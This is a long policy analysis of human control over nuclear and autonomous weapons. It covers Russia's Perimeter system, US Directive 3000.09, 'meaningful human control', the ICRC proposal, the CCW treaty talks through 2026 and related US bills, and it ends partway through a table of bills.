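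IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a semi-automatic version. If the system detected signs of a nuclear strike and had lost contact with the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a junior officer. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer, visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s. A handful of duty officers there might have had to decide on retaliation, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which fits IEEE Spectrum's description.

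There is fairly good evidence that Perimeter existed and had staffed bunkers. The claim that it could launch without any human decision rests largely on Korobushin's account, and the man who said he designed the trigger contradicted it. Both interviews survive only as summaries based on notes. It is even less certain how the system works today, if Russia still operates it.

The semi-automatic version would technically comply with a pledge of human control, since an officer would make the final decision. But the machine would already have determined that a nuclear attack had occurred, that the leaders were out of reach and that this officer should have the authority to launch. With the fully automatic version, a government could argue that a human made the decision by switching the system on, and the Lima wording does not clearly exclude that argument. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven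 of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

A system like Perimeter can be defended on safety grounds, because a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow an attack has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may also make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. If so, a government would have a reason to advertise its automation, which is hard to reconcile with a public pledge of human control. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich considered utter stupidity because the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

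## "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" over weapons

A president might order a nuclear launch once, if ever, but an army at war decides to use force many times a day. Several people share each of those decisions. A planner chooses the area, a commander approves the mission and an operator launches the weapon, whose own sensors may then determine what it hits. There are two competing standards for how much of the decision must stay with people. The US military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners and many other governments want the stricter "meaningful human control". Neither standard necessarily requires a person to approve each target.

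### The American directive, clause by clause

The American standard comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the department replaced in January 2023 with a new version of the same title. Under both versions, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. These may be individual targets or a "specific target group", which the 2023 version explains as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific target group. If an officer sends a weapon against six tanks on a ridge, it is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the officer sent it to destroy any tank of that model. A semi-autonomous weapon may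 still use software to find, track and rank targets and to time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The central rule covers both kinds of weapon, and its wording hardly changed between 2012 and 2023. The department must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each part of that sentence is looser than it first seems:

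- The duty concerns design. A weapon has to give people the opportunity to use their judgment, and it is left to other provisions, on training and on the law of war, to make sure that they use it well.
- The judgment may come from a commander as well as an operator, so an officer who planned the mission hours earlier can supply it.
- Neither version defines "appropriate levels". The plural suggests that the right level varies from weapon to weapon.
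- The judgment is about "the use of force", which is broader than a target. Sending a weapon into an area for an afternoon is a decision to use force, even if nobody yet knows what it will hit.

The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. It also sets out how to get permission for weapons that it defines as attacking without further intervention. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

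Other provisions make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period that matches what the commander and operator intended, and the 2023 version adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop the attack or ask an operator for further input. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions off. These engineering requirements would rule out a weapon that roamed wherever its software directed it.

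### Who approves a weapon, and when

The directive relies mainly on a special review by senior officials, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. If engineers later change its algorithms, targets or operating environment enough that the original approval no longer fits, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

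| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Approval before operational use | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
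| Supervised defensive weapons that skip the review | Those protecting bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft from sudden or massed attack, if they do not select people as targets | The same, plus those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment is the only permitted target |
| Urgent waiver by the deputy secretary of defense | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no exception stated |

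Both versions also exempt semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. The defensive exemption exists because a crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve each interception. The rule about human judgment still applies to all the exempt weapons. No exemption covers autonomous weapons that select people as targets, so the directive allows them only with senior approval.

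The waiver is broader in the 2023 version than in the 2012 one, though perhaps by less than it appears. The deputy secretary may now waive the whole senior review, including its legal check. But a separate provision, not mentioned in the waiver, still requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to acquire. The waiver also does not cover the central rule on human judgment.

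The directive also does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and it binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it therefore does not govern the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or the use of autonomous weapons in policing and border control. The directive also omits software that selects targets for others to attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include both the software that combines sensor data and picks targets and the drone that delivers the explosive. If a program nominates a hundred buildings and officers shell them with ordinary artillery, the directive does not apply, because the guns are not autonomous and the program does not count as a weapon.

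Some Pentagon leaders thought the 2012 directive was stricter than it was. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, there was confusion about the purpose of the senior review, and some leaders treated it as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. The 2023 revision was partly meant to correct that impression. The directive may therefore have restrained development before 2023 more because officials were wary of an unfamiliar procedure than because of its terms, and the clearer text removes some of that caution.

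### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the 2023 version is the latest whose contents are known.

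The president's order leaves the department a lot of freedom. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The order does not use the phrase "human judgment". A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). No such revision had yet been made, but his concern was reasonable because the order's stated aim is to speed up the adoption of AI.

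The same order rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance", which appears to include the White House framework on nuclear decisions. If so, the order removed the American rule that went further than the Lima statement, and only a replacement policy could restore it.

Military doctrine has been moving in the same direction. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting principles that describe a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, adds that under the principles "completely autonomous systems" may be needed. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike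 targets by itself. This reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with the document's description of a possible future. The directive's central rule would not have to change to permit the shift.

The directive requires AI in weapons to conform to the department's ethical principles for AI, and there is also some evidence about how closely weapons developers follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about later guidelines that grew out of those principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is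 small, some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons. Still, the three officials' uncertainty is a bad sign, because the directive makes continued monitoring a condition of approval for an autonomous weapon.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. The British government had already said that people would control its weapons, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that control would involve.

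The last words of the group's formula set it apart from the American one. An "attack" is a unit in the laws of war. The people who plan or decide on an attack must check that the target is military, and must call it off if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An attack can include several shots but is much smaller than a campaign, so a general who approves a month-long offensive has not thereby controlled each attack in it.

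No treaty defines "meaningful", and supporters describe it in different ways. Most accounts include three components:

- **Understanding.** The people using the weapon know how it recognises a target, what might confuse it and what is likely to be in the area where it will operate.
- **Limits.** They restrict what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, so that what they knew when they launched it is still true when it strikes.
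- **Power to intervene.** Someone can stop the weapon in time if circumstances change.

These components can partly substitute for one another. A missile that hits a ship thirty seconds after launch may need no abort button, because little can change in thirty seconds. A drone that searches for six hours needs either a working communications link or an area where nothing relevant will change. For this reason, many supporters of meaningful human control would accept some weapons that choose among targets on their own. Asaro's standard is stricter because it requires a human to judge legitimacy in every case.

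Forty-two states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the Geneva weapons talks in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. British doctrine, which the site also quotes, uses both "meaningful" and "appropriate", aiming for meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". A government's choice of label is a poor guide to what it would require.

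### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, made a more concrete proposal in 2021. It asked states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

The prohibitions would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, such as one that keeps learning after launch and changes what it treats as a target. They would also cover weapons designed or used to apply force directly against people. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter report on the Geneva talks, quotes Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, on the "fundamental ethical concern" about letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions. The report also describes the Red Cross's practical concern that an autonomous weapon could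 not tell soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects, from soldiers who are still fighting.

The Red Cross's restrictions would apply to every other autonomous weapon. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and there would be limits on how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. They could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and people would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off. The restrictions turn most components of meaningful human control into conditions a lawyer could check. They are also much more demanding than the directive, which limits time and area only to what the commander intended and has no rule about the presence of civilians beyond the existing laws of war.

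### Judgment or control

The United States explained its preference for "judgment" in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. It argued in part that a person can have control without exercising judgment. An operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex, for instance, has plenty of control but exercises very little judgment. A person can also exercise judgment by giving up control. For example, a guided missile that corrects its own course after launch may carry out the operator's intention better than an unguided one, although the operator no longer directs it.

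The United States argues for "appropriate" on the grounds that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A ship's crew defending itself against a dozen incoming missiles needs the system to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot, and the targets are machines over open water. A patrol looking for a gunman in a market can usually take longer, and a mistake there could kill civilians. A rule strict enough for the patrol might leave the ship unable to defend itself.

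Critics answer that if "appropriate" can cover both cases, it rules out almost nothing. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive recognises the value of human judgment but faults the revision for not clarifying the phrase. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, made the same complaint. The department both writes the standard and decides whether a weapon meets it. If "appropriate" means whatever suits the mission, an official could decide, without breaking the standard, that a fast-moving battle calls for hardly any human judgment once the weapon has been launched.

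The critics seem right about the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The American argument against "control," that an operator may approve by reflex, is a good objection to requiring control alone, but the word "meaningful" is there to exclude that operator. The argument for flexibility is better. A standard has to vary with the weapon and the setting, but that doesn't mean it needs no minimum. The Red Cross proposal varies its restrictions with the circumstances and still rules some weapons out. "Meaningful" would be as empty as "appropriate" if nobody specified the components, and a treaty that adopted "meaningful human control" without them would gain little.

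### Two hours over a valley

The following example shows where the standards differ. A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. Suppose a commander knows that the enemy is moving air-defence radars around a valley ten kilometres by ten. At noon an operator launches a munition that recognises the signal of one military radar model. It must stay inside the valley and shut down safely at two o'clock if it has found nothing. At half past one it detects a radar that nobody on the commander's staff knew about, and destroys it.

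Under Directive 3000.09 the munition is autonomous, because the commander chose a type of target rather than a specific target group. The defensive exemption does not apply, even if an operator watches by video, because the munition is used to attack. It would need senior approval before formal development and again before use. It could well get that approval, since the commander judged the target type, the area and the period, and the munition stays within those limits. The directive does not require anyone to approve the dive at half past one. If the staff had instead located three particular radars at noon and sent the munition against those, with tactics that made it likely to encounter only them, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

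Meaningful human control requires more information about the same flight. The operator would have to know how often the munition mistakes another transmitter for the military radar, and the commander would have to know who lives in the valley and what might enter it. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 120 kilometres in two hours, so the valley could be empty at noon and full of refugees by half past one. Most supporters of the standard would probably accept the mission in a remote valley with a closed road and a reliable abort link. They would probably reject it over a town, or if the enemy could jam the link and the munition would continue without it. Some would object to the two hours in any case, and the phrase "meaningful human control" does not settle whether they are right.

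The Red Cross proposal could allow the mission in the remote valley. An air-defence radar is military by nature, its fixed signal makes the munition's behaviour fairly predictable, and the mission is limited in time and area. It would also have to be clear that no civilians were present, and a person would have to be able to switch the munition off. The attack might kill the radar's crew, but the proposed ban on targeting people would not prohibit it, because the target would be the radar.

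If the munition instead carried a camera and attacked any person holding a rifle, in the same area and for the same two hours, its classification under the directive and the approvals required would not change. The legal review would be much harder to pass, because shepherds and police officers also carry rifles, and a surrendering soldier may still be holding one. The reviewers could refuse approval, and probably should. But they would have to base the refusal on the laws of war and their own assessment of the risks, because the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not distinguish a person from a radar.

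Meaningful human control is much harder to maintain when a munition targets people instead of military radars. A radar that is a lawful target at launch is very likely to still be one 90 minutes later, but a soldier can surrender in two seconds. The user's judgment that a soldier is a lawful target can therefore become outdated almost immediately after launch, and limiting where and how long the munition operates doesn't solve this. The user would need to look at each person shortly before the strike. The Red Cross would completely prohibit a munition that targets people, even if its camera never made a mistake.

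The designers could add a step in which the munition sends an operator a picture and waits for the operator to select the person as a target. The munition would then no longer be autonomous under the directive or fall under the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If it had no other mode, it would also not need the Pentagon's senior review, even if the operator had only three seconds to look at each picture.

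## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Neither "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor "meaningful human control" is part of international law. Since 2014 states have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners and about 100 governments want a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties agreed instead to spend two more years working on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

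### How one state can stop a text

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) gives this as the main reason for the lack of progress, and names India and Russia as the states that had most recently blocked a move to negotiations.

Procedural decisions also require consensus, so an objection to the agenda or to the presence of observers can use up days that delegates meant to spend on weapons. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft final report.

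Consensus has the advantage that the states with the most advanced weapons have accepted whatever the talks produce, but the talks rarely produce much. The CCW has not restricted a new kind of weapon for about 30 years, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites The Guardian in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here").

### From discussion to a set of elements

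Experts first met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, only to discuss the issue, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles. These put international law above any weapon system and require humans to take responsibility for the use of autonomous weapons "at all times", according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report. The principles do not require a person to choose the target, so a state could accept them without reserving any particular decision for a person.

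The talks nearly stalled in 2021. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, several delegations, especially India and Cuba, objected to most of the expert group's draft report, and the chair had to issue it as a summary under his own name. That December, Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties again recognised the 2019 principles and sent the subject back to the experts. Stern quotes the American delegation as arguing that a non-binding text would clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour.

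The group received its first three-year mandate in 2023, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a diplomatic briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands. A month earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for a treaty by 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the group would work until 2026 without negotiating a treaty.

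The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a single draft that he revised between sessions so delegates could argue about sentences as well as general positions. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This seems broad enough to include targeting software on one machine and a separate drone that carries out the strike, if the two work together without a person in between.

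After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted the final "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented them to delegates the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements describe the weapons, affirm that the laws of war apply to them, and require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. They also cover accountability and ways of reducing risk throughout a weapon's life. The central requirement therefore uses both of the rival terms, "control" and "judgment".

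In the last week of negotiations on the text, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only the laws of war instead of all international law, which leaves out policing.

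After about 15 hours of amendments, the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-selected military targets before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. This deletion matters more for the question of who decides, because the clause would have reserved a specific step for a human. Without it, a state could read the text as loosely as it could read the Pentagon's directive.

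Even the longer draft was weaker than the ICRC wanted. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the existing elements and add two parts of its 2021 proposal, the ban on targeting people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

### How many states want a treaty

Counts of support for new rules range from 76 states to 163, mainly because they measure different things.

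| Date | What states supported | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UN resolution urging the experts to finish, preferably by the end of 2025 | 161 |
| 2025 | UN resolution to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 |
| August 2026 | A binding instrument, as a general position | 130 |
| September 2026 | Moving to negotiations on binding rules | 76 |
| October 2026 | UN resolution calling for negotiations | 163 |
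| November 2026 | A treaty, in statements at the Review Conference | More than 95 |

Stop Killer Robots supplied the figures for 2024, 2025, and August and November 2026. Human Rights Watch gives the September figure and adds that 70 of the 76 states were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members.

The First Committee, where all members of the UN General Assembly discuss disarmament, voted on the resolution on 29 October. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the newspaper that China was being deliberately ambiguous. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

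The number of yes votes barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but the request became more demanding, from asking experts to finish their work to asking governments to negotiate. Still, a General Assembly resolution can only recommend negotiations. At least 35 of the 163 supporters had no vote in Geneva because they were not parties to the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

### The Seventh Review Conference

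The parties review the convention every five years, and their seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on a binding instrument. They wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year negotiating mandate in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process in early October to produce a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reported.

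Guterres opened the week with a video message asking states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

Procedural disputes then took up much of the week. Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Before the conference, Excélsior had reported that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. If that was the motive, part of the delay was unrelated to autonomous weapons, but the consensus rule still let Russia hold up the talks.

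Delegates closed many of the discussions to campaigners and observers. On the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several states that are not parties to the convention, according to Antena 3. The disputes also prevented the formal review of the convention and its existing protocols, which was the conference's original purpose.

Russia, one of the main opponents, had told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but said that each state should choose the form of control, a principle that would bind Russia to very little. The United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty, although its delegation cited the unwritten Shenzhen understanding, telling the Geneva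 conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons in their meetings that week. Israel also opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency.

Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept. This makes Russia the more immediate cause of the deadlock, but its agreement alone would probably not have produced a treaty mandate, because the United States had also wanted a non-binding text.

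The accounts of Europe's position conflict. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states supported or would accept a new protocol, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among those that opposed binding law and preferred a softer agreement. Both could be true of a government that would accept a treaty but did not want to push for one. France was trying to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a reposted news report.

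The parties reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some states had refused to accept the verb "negotiate". Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* reported that they accepted *élaborer* instead. English-language reports use "elaborate" or "develop".

### What the new mandate asks for

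Under the mandate, the expert group will continue in 2027 and 2028. It is to develop, by consensus, an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

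The parties had already used the verb in 2021, so it is less of a retreat than it looks. Later CCW reports from the UN (2022) and the UN (2025) give the official wording of the two previous mandates, and the verb's object has changed each time.

| Decided in | Task of the expert group |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature |
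| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, and recommend its legal form |

The group's work has progressed from possible measures to parts of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself, but nothing in the mandate makes agreement on a binding treaty more likely. The group would need consensus to recommend one, so Russia or the United States could block the recommendation in 2028 as easily as they blocked the negotiating mandate in 2026. The group could also fulfil its mandate with a voluntary code.

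Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could focus on either what it achieved or what it lacked. According to A News, she stressed that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and told states to find a way to deliver what 163 of them had asked for in October.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Nakamitsu is right that the option is still open, but it was also still open after the 2021 conference. Austria had warned in September that another discussion mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes.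 That warning seems justified, since they are mostly about whether states want to be bound, and two more years of expert drafting won't change that.

### Softer routes

A non-binding text avoids part of this problem, because governments can endorse it without ratification and can go ahead even if another government refuses. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will follow practices such as legal review, thorough testing, operator training, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapons, but it applies to military AI in general, including decision support, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover.

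The declaration came out at the first in a series of international summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague. The second took place in Seoul in 2024, a few months before Lima, and China reportedly declined to sign its text.

In 2025 the General Assembly also voted by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI as a whole. The United States and Russia voted against the exchanges, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had earlier helped promote voluntary rules, so its vote suggests that the Trump administration objected to the UN as a forum as well as to binding law.

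On the same day the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, but not China.

The resolution went further than the Lima statement of a year before, so the American vote was not necessarily a retreat from that statement. The resolution covered whole systems instead of only the decision to use the weapons, and it presented human control as an interim measure until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. A government could reject both provisions and still want a president to decide on launch. Even so, the vote shows that Washington found it much easier to accept one sentence in a bilateral summary than a related rule in a UN text.

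### Negotiating without the military powers

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN, and used the General Assembly for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Supporters can set the rules there so that a single objection doesn't block the text. Human Rights Watch recommended this route in 2022. Its arms adviser Bonnie Docherty said during the 2026 conference that states can agree on treaties in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reported.

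Another advantage is that the text could be stricter. Negotiators would not need Russian or American consent, so they could restore the clause on checking targets and add the ban on weapons that target people.

The drawback is that the powers that object would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three earlier treaties. Diplomats at the 2021 conference warned that a ban would be of little use if only a few dozen countries without autonomous weapons adopted it, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Campaigners reply that a ban among willing states puts pressure on the rest, and cite the landmine treaty as an example. The same report overstated the success of earlier bans, even in 2021, when it described landmines and cluster munitions as practically outlawed worldwide. In 2025, Finland, Poland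 and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

The usefulness of a smaller treaty would depend on which states joined. Human Rights Watch lists Australia, Britain, South Korea and Turkey, along with the largest powers, among the countries investing heavily in this technology. A treaty that included those four would restrain several important developers even without the United States and Russia. But three of the four reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement in November. The diplomats' objection is therefore strong for now, though it would weaken if those three governments changed their minds.

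Article 8 of the CCW offers a compromise between staying and leaving. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN secretary-general, who then asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 parties) agrees, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. A single state could not prevent the conference from meeting.

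By September, 70 parties had said they supported negotiations, five more than Article 8 requires to call a conference. Some of them may have been willing to sign a joint statement but not to call a conference that the United States and Russia opposed. Russia told the September meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. That objection would not apply directly to an Article 8 conference, which would be part of the CCW, but the states attending would still have to agree on how to adopt a text. Any resulting protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

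## Bills in the US Congress and limits set by AI suppliers

The US Congress can pass laws on military AI without a rival state's consent, and it has considered proposals on both nuclear launch and autonomous weapons. Several of them have ended up in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy and authorises spending for the armed forces. Congress has enacted a policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons, but by late November 2026 it had not passed a law requiring human judgment over autonomous weapons. At that time, an AI company that had tried to keep its own limit on such weapons was fighting the Pentagon in court.

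### A policy statement that became law

President Biden signed the defence act for fiscal 2025 in December 2024. Section 1638 states that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how nuclear weapons function or alter the checks on orders from command authorities, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section also states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

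Section 1638 differs from the policy that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, although the technology news site Nextgov treated them as the same in *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024). The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while section 1638 protects the human actions that follow the president's decision. If the Pentagon built an automatic link from the president's order to the missile silos, it would comply with the Lima sentence but depart from section 1638.

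Section 1638 also allows AI in the earlier steps. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, notes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI can be used in early warning and strategic communications.

Encode also describes the section as ensuring that final authorisation stays "firmly under human control", which overstates its force. The section states what AI "should not" do, but it doesn't prohibit any system, withhold any money or set a penalty. If the Pentagon automated one of the protected steps, members of Congress could cite the section in a hearing but could not point to a ban that an official had broken. The section is still harder to undo than the 2024 White House framework, because a president can't repeal a statute alone.

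The defence act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The most notable require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models it uses. Both duties are binding, but neither requires the Pentagon to reserve any decision for a person.

### The nuclear funding ban

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues had already proposed a stricter nuclear rule, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. It would have barred federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that is not subject to "meaningful human control". According to AGORA's entry on the bill (2023), the ban also covered systems that select nuclear targets without such control, so it would have applied before the president's decision as well as after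 it.

The House version had 21 Democratic and 5 Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's entry (2023). The two chambers sent the bill to committee within a week of each other, and ProPublica's entry for the Senate version (2023) lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

The bill would have changed little in practice. Pentagon policy already required a human in the loop for a nuclear launch, as Engadget pointed out in *US lawmakers introduce bill to prevent AI-controlled nuclear launches*. Most bills die in committee, so its failure is weak evidence that members opposed the idea. Congress enacted a similar principle about 19 months later, but as a policy statement without the funding ban, so the two measures differed mainly in legal force.

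### The 2026 bills on lethal force

In 2026, four Democratic senators proposed bills to regulate autonomous weapons while US forces were using AI heavily in a war in Iran. Two of the bills also covered nuclear weapons.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Furthest stage known by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act (2023) | Bar funds for nuclear launch or targeting without meaningful human control | Lapsed in committee |
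| Section 1638 (2024) | Declares a policy on AI and nuclear weapons | Law |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Require a human to authorise autonomous lethal strikes and nuclear launches | Introduced |
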